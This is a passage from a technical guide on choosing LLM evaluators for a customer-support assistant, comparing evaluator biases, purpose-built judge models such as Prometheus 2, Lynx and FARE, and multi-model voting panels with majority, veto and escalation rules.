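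On average, even unrelated models share many of their errors. Kim and colleagues, whose 71-model results appear earlier, also examined 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Choosing an unrelated evaluator therefore removes some of the overlap but leaves most of it.

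In the smaller set, which contains more commercial models, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. A strong evaluator still makes fewer errors than a weak one, but the overlap in errors limits the benefit of a vote among several models.

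An evaluator's ability also affects whether it scores other models too high or too low. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. It marked a right answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A team that pairs a strong assistant with a weak evaluator should therefore expect the evaluator to reject some good replies.

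### Biases that a new provider brings along

Some evaluator preferences have little to do with which model wrote the answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five evaluators from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on pairs of answers that should have been ties. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other was plain prose. In another, the two answers were identical, so only position could matter. In a third, one answer was a padded version of the other. A score of 1 means the evaluator always chose the formatted, first or longer answer, and a score of −1 means it always chose the other one.

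| Evaluator | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias was at most 0.04, so formatting had a larger effect on every evaluator. That figure probably understates position bias, because it is easy to declare a tie between two identical answers. On 400 ordinary pairs, Soumik recorded a tie whenever reversing the order changed the verdict, which added 33 to 69 ties, depending on the evaluator.

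A preference for formatting isn't necessarily a mistake, since headings and lists can make technical text easier to read. In a small check, two people chose the formatted version in 57% of 30 pairs. Four of the evaluators chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The two people often disagreed, so the 57% is a rough figure, but those four evaluators still chose the formatted version much more often.

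A team that switched its evaluator from Gemini to Claude would therefore keep nearly all of the formatting bias, while one that switched from GPT-4o to either would introduce it. If a new version of the assistant uses more bullet points, these evaluators may score it higher even though customers wouldn't notice an improvement. The simplest remedy is to strip the formatting from both versions' outputs before grading. Asking the evaluators to reason step by step reduced the bias only partly, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

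These tests date from spring 2025, but newer models behave similarly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, slightly more than the average advantage a model gave its own answer. Longer answers may be more complete, so probably only part of this difference is bias.

### Checking an evaluator's lineage and ability

A team can look for four kinds of relationship before it chooses an evaluator:

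- **The model behind the product.** A vendor's own-brand assistant or grading tool may run on another company's model. Kim and colleagues found two models, sold by Google and by the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.
- **The generator's training data.** If the shop trained its assistant on GPT-4's replies, GPT-4 and its siblings are relatives of the assistant, whatever the base model is called.
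- **The evaluator's training data.** A developer may have trained the evaluator on text or verdicts from the generator.
- **The other candidates.** In a comparison, the evaluator should be equally related to all the versions, or to none of them.

Because developers seldom disclose their training data, a direct test is worth running. The team has two evaluators grade the same replies from the assistant and from a model of another family. Suppose the pass rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

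| | Related evaluator | Unrelated evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's assistant | 90% | 83% |
| Another family's model | 80% | 78% |

The related evaluator scores the model from its own family 7 points higher than the second evaluator does, but scores the other model only 2 points higher. The 5-point difference is an estimate of favouritism that general leniency can't explain. *CoEval* describes this kind of calculation. It works only if the second evaluator is unrelated to both models, and human labels are still needed to determine which evaluator is closer to the truth.

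An evaluator's ability can matter more than whether it comes from a different model family, as the dental coaching project showed. Some replies from the project's Qwen-based coach hit the length limit, and nearly all of those had trailed off into repeated, unrelated or invented text. Qwen3.8-27B, the evaluator from the coach's own family, gave these replies an average relevance score of 0.607, compared with 0.990 for normal replies. Granite-4.2-30B, an unrelated model of about the same size, gave them 0.979, compared with 0.992 for normal replies. DeShong and colleagues had no expert grades to compare with these scores, but it is hard to justify choosing an evaluator for its independence if it scores such text almost as highly as normal replies.

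Evaluators often differ widely in accuracy. Soumik tested models on 200 pairs of answers, each built so that one answer was clearly better and the other only looked good. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better answer 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 73.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 66.5%. Changing the prompt also affected accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 74% to 87% when it had to reason first.

Which weakness does more harm depends on how the shop uses the verdicts. Suppose it uses them to block bad replies, and 100 replies are wrong. A strong evaluator from the assistant's family might catch 80 of them if an unrelated model had written them, but only 70 because the assistant wrote them and the evaluator is biased towards its own family's output. If a weaker evaluator from another family catches 55, the strong one is still the better choice.

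The answer can change when the shop compares two versions of the assistant, because favouritism always shifts the result in the same direction, so more data doesn't average it out. Suppose people would prefer the new version's reply in 60 of every 100 pairs, and the old version runs on a relative of the strong evaluator. If that evaluator is otherwise right 80% of the time, it would pick the new version 56 times, but a 7-point tilt towards its own family would reduce this to 49, and the old version would wrongly win. An unrelated evaluator that is right only 65% of the time would pick the new version 53 times and so get the right result, though the shop would need over 1,000 pairs to be reasonably sure of it.

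## Tests of models trained to evaluate

A team that wants an evaluator from another model family may have to accept a less capable one. Purpose-built evaluators are meant to ease this trade-off. A developer trains an open model, often a fairly small one, to grade outputs, hoping it will grade as well as a much larger general model.

### How developers train an evaluator

Huang, Qu and colleagues describe the usual process in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024). With the choice of model and the final test added, it runs like this:

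1. The developer chooses a base model, such as a version of Llama, Mistral or Qwen.
2. It collects requests, responses from various models, and a verdict on each response. The verdicts come from people or from a large commercial model, often with written reasons.
3. It settles on a prompt format, such as one response to score from 1 to 5 or two responses to choose between.
4. It trains the base model to produce the verdict, and usually the reasons, from the request and the response.
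5. It tests the result on examples left out of the training.

Step 4 has several variants. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct verdicts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it also learns to avoid incorrect ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasons and receives a reward when its verdict matches the known one.

Step 5 can mislead if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, because a high score may only mean that the evaluator has learned patterns specific to that source.

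### Prometheus 2

The best-known early example is Prometheus 2, which Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained from two Mistral models. Most of its training data came from an earlier project, Prometheus (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023). That team wrote 50 scoring guides, each with a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 guides and wrote 20,000 instructions to go with them. For each instruction, it then wrote five responses, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score.

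For Prometheus 2, the researchers also paired the five responses, which gave 200,000 comparisons, and had GPT-4 explain the differences. They trained one copy of the base model to score responses and another to compare them, then merged the two sets of weights, roughly by averaging them. The merged model did better at both tasks than a single model trained on both kinds of data.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the right answer. People decided which answer was right in the first three tests. In the last test, the labels come from the target scores GPT-4 used when it wrote the responses.

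| Test | Mixtral 8x7B, before training | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 77.4 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| MT Bench, without ties | 71.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 |
| Auto-J Eval, without ties | 73.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Preference Bench | 84.0 | 90.7 | 85.5 |

Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4 only on Preference Bench, which the researchers built the same way as Prometheus 2's training data. On MT Bench, training added about half a point.

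The model is awkward to use for customer support. It can only score a response from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses, so it doesn't directly give the pass-or-fail verdict a shop needs to block replies. The main scoring tests also gave it a reference answer that deserved a 5, which a shop doesn't have for each new message. A shop that had one could send it to the customer instead of generating a reply.

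### Lynx and answers checked against documents

A support assistant's evaluator mostly needs to check replies against the shop's policy, and Lynx does this kind of check. It reads a question, a document and an answer, lists its reasons, and returns "pass" if the document supports the answer or "fail" if it doesn't. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) trained the model from Llama 3 on only 2,400 examples, half of them with wrong answers. GPT-4o made the wrong answers by subtly changing correct ones, and also wrote the reasons that Lynx learned to give.

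The researchers tested Lynx on HaluBench, their own collection of 15,000 examples from six sources:

| Source of the test examples | In Lynx's training data? | Llama 3 70B | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | Yes | 69.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| CovidQA | Yes | 85.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 82.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| RAGTruth | Yes | 83.8% | 80.2% | 84.3% |
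| HaluEval | No | 87.0% | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| FinanceBench | No | 72.7% | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| Average | | 80.1% | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Lynx's lead over GPT-4o comes from the first three rows, where GPT-4o altered correct answers to make both the training and test data. On the two sources that Lynx had not trained on, it averaged 84.9%, compared with 86.6% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama 3. Training therefore improved its accuracy on new sources, but not enough to overtake GPT-4o.

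RAGTruth is closest to the shop's situation, because language models made its errors on their own. Only 160 of its 900 test answers contain an error, so an evaluator that passed every answer would score 82.2%, which is more than Lynx scored. Lynx's score doesn't show how many of the errors it caught. Retraining Lynx with 2,000 more RAGTruth examples raised its score on that test to 85.8%. A shop that trains an evaluator should probably use its assistant's real mistakes rather than invented ones.

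Lynx also takes the document as given, so it should pass a reply that correctly quotes an outdated policy.

A later 8B version of Lynx beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HaluBench by 2.2%, according to Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model*. Patronus AI has since retired the product and closed its evaluation platform, according to its *Lynx* page. Anyone who downloaded the original open weights can keep using them but would have to do any retraining themselves.

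### Trained evaluators of 2025 and 2026

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) trained their FARE models on far more data: 2.5 million examples covering five kinds of grading, with responses from many different models. Their training method falls between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model attempts each example four times, and the researchers train it on one attempt that reached the correct verdict, then repeat the process with the improved model.

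FARE-20B did better than the other open trained evaluators in their comparison, including some with 70 billion parameters. The more useful comparison for a shop is with general models. FARE-20B started as gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct answer to a hard problem (JudgeBench) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
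| Judging content despite differences in style (RM-Bench) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Checking an answer against a reference (VerifyBench-Hard) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| Finding the wrong step in a maths solution (ProcessBench) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Judging the use of software tools (When2Call) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |

Training helped most in the last two rows, where it brought a fairly small model level with GPT-5. In the first three, it added between 0.6 and 4.9 points, and a team would have gained more by using gpt-oss-120B without special training. Training added only 1.5 points in the third row, the test most like checking a reply against a policy. GPT-5 is no longer current, so the gap between the trained model and the best general models has probably grown.

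A narrower evaluator can take far fewer resources to build. *How2Everything* (2026) needed to detect failures in model-written instructions for everyday tasks. It used GPT-5 to grade 73,000 outputs, then trained Qwen 3 8B on the verdicts to create How2Judge. How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of human graders 80.5% of the time. It caught 79.6% of the outputs that human graders had failed and passed 81.4% of those they had accepted.

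If How2Judge kept those rates on the shop's 1,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong, it would catch about 80 of the wrong replies but also fail about 167 good ones. Only about a third of the replies it failed would be wrong. That may be acceptable for choosing which conversations a person should read, but not for blocking replies.

### Performance outside the training tasks

Huang and colleagues tested four trained evaluators from 2023 on tasks they had not been trained for. On its own test set, JudgeLM was almost as accurate as GPT-4 (82.4% against 84.2%). The results were very different on LLMBar, which contains ordinary pairs of answers and four sets of misleading pairs, where the wrong answer is the more polished one:

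| Evaluator | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on the four misleading sets |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0% | 23.1% to 46.8% |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0% | 16.5% to 42.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0% | 20.9% to 46.8% |
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 17.4% to 32.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

The trained evaluators scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so polish misled them. The reply Jake Moffatt received about Air Canada's fares was a polished wrong answer of this kind.

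New instructions also had little effect on the trained evaluators. Auto-J was 63.1% accurate at detecting factual errors in dialogues when prompted to look for them, and 64.5% accurate with its usual general prompt. GPT-4 scored 84.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for a single task. As evidence, they reported that DeBERTa, a much simpler text classifier, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test after being trained on JudgeLM's data, about a point lower than JudgeLM.

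These evaluators are old and small, but some newer ones have the same weakness. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, RM-R1-32B, a 2025 evaluator trained with reinforcement learning, scored 54.3% on JudgeBench but 23.9% on the use of software tools, where guessing gives 25%. The tool-use comparison favours FARE, which had seen tool-use examples in training. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) included Prometheus 2 and another trained evaluator, Selene Mini, in a pool of seven. When its method picked an extra evaluator for particular parts of LLMBar, all the listed choices were general models. This is weak evidence because each choice was made in only five or six of ten runs.

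A trained evaluator can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained evaluators on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On maths problems, accuracy fell for every base model and training method. Part of the fall may be unrelated to training, because a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

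A second comparison avoids this problem by giving the same new answers to two evaluators, one trained on old answers and one on new. The evaluator trained on new answers did better in every case. The gain reached 7.6 points for a 24B Mistral model trained with DPO but was minimal with plain fine-tuning. The newer evaluator also graded the old answers about as well as the old one did, so a team that retrains can usually stop using the old evaluator.

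Nearly all the evaluators were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on. A shop that trains an evaluator on refund and delivery questions should therefore expect it to do worse when customers start asking about a product recall. The shop can measure the drop by leaving a whole topic out of the training data, rather than a random selection of replies, and testing the evaluator on that topic.

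### A detector that checks another evaluator's verdicts

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a model to check an existing evaluator instead of training a new one. Their reasoning-based bias detector takes the question, the options and the evaluator's verdict, then generates an analysis and a label for whether the verdict looks biased. If it does, the evaluator receives the analysis and produces a new verdict. The process repeats until the detector no longer flags the verdict or the process reaches a set limit.

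The detector looks for four biases: favoring longer answers, answers in a particular position, answers said to have majority support, and answers with a cheerful tone. To train it, the researchers took questions with known answers and made a second version of each that invited one of these biases. A verdict counted as biased if the evaluator was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A larger reasoning model explained each case, and the researchers kept the roughly 1,670 explanations that reached the correct conclusion.

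The 8B detector raised the accuracy of eight general evaluators by an average of 37.2 points on the length test, 9.9 on the majority test and 8.5 on the tone test. The length test was extreme because the correct option was a bare number and the wrong one included long working. On that test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 22.6% to 87.0%.

On existing benchmarks, the 8B detector helped much less, adding 1.0 to 2.1 points on average. The 14B version added 4.6 to 11.1 points, which is a more realistic guide to what the method can do.

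Most of the improvement may come from the written analysis rather than from detecting bias. Telling GPT-4o only that its verdict looked biased raised its score on the length test from 71.6% to 76.4%. Adding the written analysis raised it to 91.2%. The analysis compares the options, so it works much like a second opinion from another evaluator.

None of the four biases is self-preference, so these results don't show that the detector would make GPT-4 a fairer judge of its own replies. The original evaluator also still gives the final verdict, and larger evaluators, such as GPT-4o, often kept their answer despite the warning.

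In the same paper, Skywork's evaluator, built on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 1 to 7 points higher than plain Llama on the three tests with two options, but 25 points lower on the tone test, which had three or four options. Prometheus 2 did worse than plain Llama on all four tests, and was right only 1.4% of the time when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer.

### How independent a trained evaluator is

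A purpose-built evaluator usually has its own name and developer, so it can look unrelated to every generator. But it inherits the family of its base model and may have learned from another family's text:

| Evaluator | Base model's developer | Where its training verdicts or reasons came from |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
| Lynx | Meta | GPT-4o |
| FARE-20B | OpenAI | Its own attempts, checked against labels from people, answer keys and large models |
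| FARE-8B | Alibaba (Qwen) | The same method, after initial training on a larger Qwen model's text |
| How2Judge | Alibaba (Qwen) | GPT-5 |

Four of these five models have a clear link to OpenAI, which matters for a shop whose assistant runs on GPT-4 but would matter much less if the assistant ran on Claude. FARE-8B is the most independent, but it is weaker than FARE-20B on every test in the earlier table except the one on software tools.

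Prometheus 2 has the closest link to GPT-4, which wrote nearly all of its training data, including the responses. This raises the risk of preference leakage, although GPT-4 wrote the bad responses as well as the good ones, so its style alone didn't predict a high score. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, so Prometheus 2 may have learned to reward responses that resemble GPT-4's best work.

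The more likely inheritance is GPT-4's judgement. If GPT-4 wrongly thought that a certain kind of response deserved a 5, Prometheus 2 learned that too, and it could miss the same errors as a GPT-4 assistant without favouring the assistant's style. The correlations between its scores and those of other graders on one benchmark, FLASK, give a rough idea of the size of this effect:

| Compared with scores from | Mixtral 8x7B, before training | Prometheus 2 8x7B | Rise |
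|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.483 | 0.659 | 0.176 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.495 | 0.626 | 0.131 |
| People | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.135 |

Training brought the model closer to all three, and slightly closer to GPT-4 than to the others. Most of what it learned therefore seems to be general grading skill, with a smaller part specific to GPT-4. How2Judge's agreement with GPT-5 is 10 points higher than its agreement with people, which also suggests some model-specific learning, though people's own inconsistency could explain some of the gap.

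### Cost, hosting and changes of policy

Price used to be a strong argument for training an evaluator. In 2023 Kim, Shin and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4 grade 1,000 cases for each of 16 models at over $2,000, or about 12 cents per verdict. *How2Everything* reports paying about $15 for 7,000 verdicts from GPT-5, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price, a company grading 1,000 replies a day would spend about $780 a year. Long conversations and policy documents would raise the figure, but an engineer's time to train and maintain an evaluator could easily cost more. Training makes more sense for a company that grades millions of replies.

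The bias detector adds about 0.24 cents to the cost of each verdict, roughly the price of a whole verdict from GPT-5, and takes 1.5 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. Trained evaluators can be faster because they are smaller, and FARE can also give only the verdict, without its reasons.

To save money, Huang and colleagues tested a method in which a trained evaluator grades every output and GPT-4 regrades only those the trained evaluator was unsure about. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the API cost. If a company's assistant runs on GPT-4, though, GPT-4 would be grading its own replies in the hardest cases.

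Private hosting is a better reason to consider a trained evaluator, though a general open model offers the same advantages. With either, customers' messages stay on the company's machines, and the evaluator changes only when the company changes it, whereas a commercial provider can update its model at any time. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trains models to build web pages, normally with GPT-5.6 Terra as the evaluator. Its developers found that self-hosted open models could replace Terra if their verdicts matched people's experience closely enough. Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker open model, graded less accurately, and the model trained on its verdicts turned out worse.

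The work a policy change requires depends on where the evaluator gets the policy. Lynx reads it from the prompt, so if the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, it only has to replace the document. An evaluator that learned the 30-day rule from thousands of labelled replies needs new labels and more training, though the amount can be modest. Xu and colleagues used 15,000 extra examples to adapt FARE-20B to grading code, which raised its accuracy at judging software tests by 10.5 points. Singh and colleagues found that, for two of their three models, updating an existing evaluator worked almost as well on new answers as training one from scratch.

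Even with the policy in the prompt, a trained evaluator may keep applying what it learned, as Auto-J did when its instructions changed. The shop can test for this before the new policy takes effect by having the evaluator grade replies that grant refunds between day 15 and day 30, once with each version of the policy. Every verdict should change from pass to fail.

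## Tests of panels drawn from several model families

A team that doesn't want to train an evaluator can let several general models vote. For example, the shop could have Claude, Gemini and Qwen each grade a GPT-4 reply and go with the majority. If the models have different biases and make different mistakes, two of them can outvote the one that is wrong.

### Three small evaluators in place of GPT-4

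The best-known test of this idea is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). It replaced GPT-4, the usual evaluator at the time, with three smaller models: Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI.

The researchers used six test sets. Five contained factual questions with reference answers, so the evaluators only judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority verdict counted. The sixth contained hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, and for these they averaged the evaluators' scores. The first three columns of the table show agreement with people (Cohen's kappa), and the last shows the correlation between each evaluator's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes.

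| Evaluator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column, partly because of GPT-4's prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions to 0.725, which cut the panel's lead there from 0.136 to 0.038.

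The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so it was seven to eight times cheaper. It was cheaper because it used small models. A panel of three large models costs about three times as much as a single large model.

Pooling also reduced self-preference. On one set of multi-step questions, each evaluator inflated its own model's accuracy more than any other evaluator did. The panel's figures stayed closer to those from human evaluators, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. One reason may be that some models overrate their own answers and others underrate them, as the equal-quality test showed, so averaging partly cancels their biases. But as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UDA*, averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the evaluators share, such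 as a preference for long answers.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Suppose three evaluators each miss 20 of 100 wrong replies, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote passes a wrong reply only if at least two evaluators miss it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so the panel misses about 10 wrong replies instead of 20. If all three miss the same 20 replies, the panel does no better than one evaluator.

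Real evaluators fall somewhere in between, and the effective number of votes measures where. Mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of one evaluator's marks. The average of n independent evaluators has a variance of v/n. For k evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is:

v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives:

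effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli applied this formula, which comes from survey sampling, to nine evaluators from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evaluators labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the evaluator decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had also labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

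On MNLI, the average correlation over all 36 pairs of evaluators was 0.391, so the nine evaluators were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, three evaluators would be worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 votes and five would be worth 1.95. A panel of any size would be worth less than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Difference | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
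|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | +0.2 | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | −6.5 | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | −2.5 | 96.3% |

All nine evaluators gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the evaluators' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some correlation is unavoidable because everyone makes more errors on hard items. The predictions in the last column already allow for this by letting error rates vary with how much people disagreed about an item. On MNLI, difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But an item that people find easy can still be hard for every model, so the true share may be larger. People's errors were less correlated than the models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same datasets.

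Choosing evaluators from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best evaluator from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. This matches the earlier finding that accurate models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers.

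### Beating a typical evaluator or the best one

Verga and colleagues recommend panels, while Kohli found that a panel's best member usually did better alone. Their results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which was a weak evaluator on their tests. The panel beat its own best member by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and trailed it by 0.006 on HotpotQA. Kohli's panel clearly beat a typical member. On MNLI, the nine evaluators averaged 67.5%, 4.5 points below the panel.

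*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar result on seven other tests. Taking the median verdict of several evaluators was never significantly better than using the best one.

But a team often doesn't know which evaluator is best, and the best one can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's nine evaluators on SNLI, but it scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team with no human labels. Once the team has a few hundred labels, it can test each evaluator on replies from its own pipeline and may find one that does as well as the panel at a fraction of the cost.

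Giving more accurate evaluators more weight raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights.

### Majority, veto and escalation

The shop also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Under a majority rule, two passes out of three are enough. Under a veto rule, a single fail blocks the reply. Under an escalation rule, a person decides whenever the evaluators disagree.

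Suppose each of three evaluators passes 95% of acceptable replies and catches 80% of wrong ones, like the unrelated evaluator in the earlier example. The shop has 1,000 replies, 100 of them wrong. Suppose also that the person who settles disagreements is always right. The table gives the results for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.391. The correlated case assumes that the three evaluators share a single verdict on 39.1% of replies and judge the rest independently.

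| Rule | Wrong replies passed, independent errors | Wrong replies passed, correlated errors | Good replies failed, independent errors | Good replies failed, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 10 | 14 | 7 | 22 |
| Veto by any one | 1 | 8 | 128 | 96 |
| Disagreements go to a person | 1 | 8 | 0 | 18 |

With correlated errors, a veto cuts missed errors from 20 to 8 but roughly doubles false alarms, from 45 to 96. About half of the replies it blocks are fine, which may be acceptable if human agents can take over the blocked conversations. For monitoring, the majority rule is better because its pass rate of 89.2% is close to the true 90%, while the veto's is 81.2%.

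Escalation has the fewest errors of both kinds, but a person has to read 107 replies. If errors were independent, the person would read 176 replies and only one wrong reply would get through. Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of replies a person reads but let more wrong ones through, because evaluators that make the same mistake don't disagree.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured this weakness. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and altered a number in half of them. Three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, judged the statements without a source. The researchers then compared several rules, some of which had the same three models check a statement again with the source text in front of them:

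| Rule | False statements accepted | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Unanimous acceptance | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Recheck disagreements against the source | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Recheck everything the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% |
| Check everything against the source | 0% | 100% |

Rechecking disagreements recovered many true statements but did not catch the 20.1% of false statements that all three models had accepted. A panel of larger models from the same three families unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small models.

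Zhou and Lin recommend rechecking what the majority accepts when sources are expensive to obtain. The shop already has its policy and can put it in every evaluator's prompt, so the last row applies. The perfect scores are a best case, because the source directly contradicted each altered number. The scientific claims were harder, and some false ones were still accepted when the models had the evidence.

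In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) found that the veto rule has a stronger effect in larger panels. They had six open models write 492 queries for an online shop's database and ran each query to see if it was correct. The same models then evaluated the queries in every possible combination. Some single evaluators accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Pairs and trios requiring unanimous approval did slightly better. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected many more correct ones than smaller panels did.

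### Evaluators that pass almost everything

A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single evaluator when each evaluator misses more than half of them. In the made-up example, GPT-4 catches 40 of its 100 wrong replies. Three evaluators that each catch 40, and whose misses are independent, would catch only 35 by majority vote.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models, and checking five of those took about 200 hours. Most evaluators passed over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of the 14.

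A majority vote of the 14 evaluators caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore used a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four evaluators call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and passed 95.5% of the valid ones. At those rates, the shop would catch about 31 of its 100 wrong replies and fail about 41 of its 900 good ones. It would make 14 calls per reply and still miss more errors than GPT-4 does on its own in the made-up example.

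Lowering the threshold to a single vote would catch more errors but could also reject many valid comments. All 14 evaluators missed the same quarter or so of the invalid comments, so a one-vote veto could catch at most about three quarters of them. Only 58% of the valid comments got a correct verdict from every evaluator, so the veto could reject up to 42% of those. The shop could end up blocking as many as 378 good replies to catch about 75 wrong ones.

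The veto helped more with the estimated average. The worst single evaluator misjudged one model's share of valid comments by 17.6 percentage points. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the group's research centre, AICET, gives a worst error of 14.8 points for majority voting and 2.8 for the veto. Much of that difference came from the nearly 10% of verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format. After the researchers repaired most of these, majority voting's worst error fell to 4.8 points. A team building a panel should therefore decide in advance how to count missing verdicts, since counting them as passes or fails can change the result more than the voting rule does.

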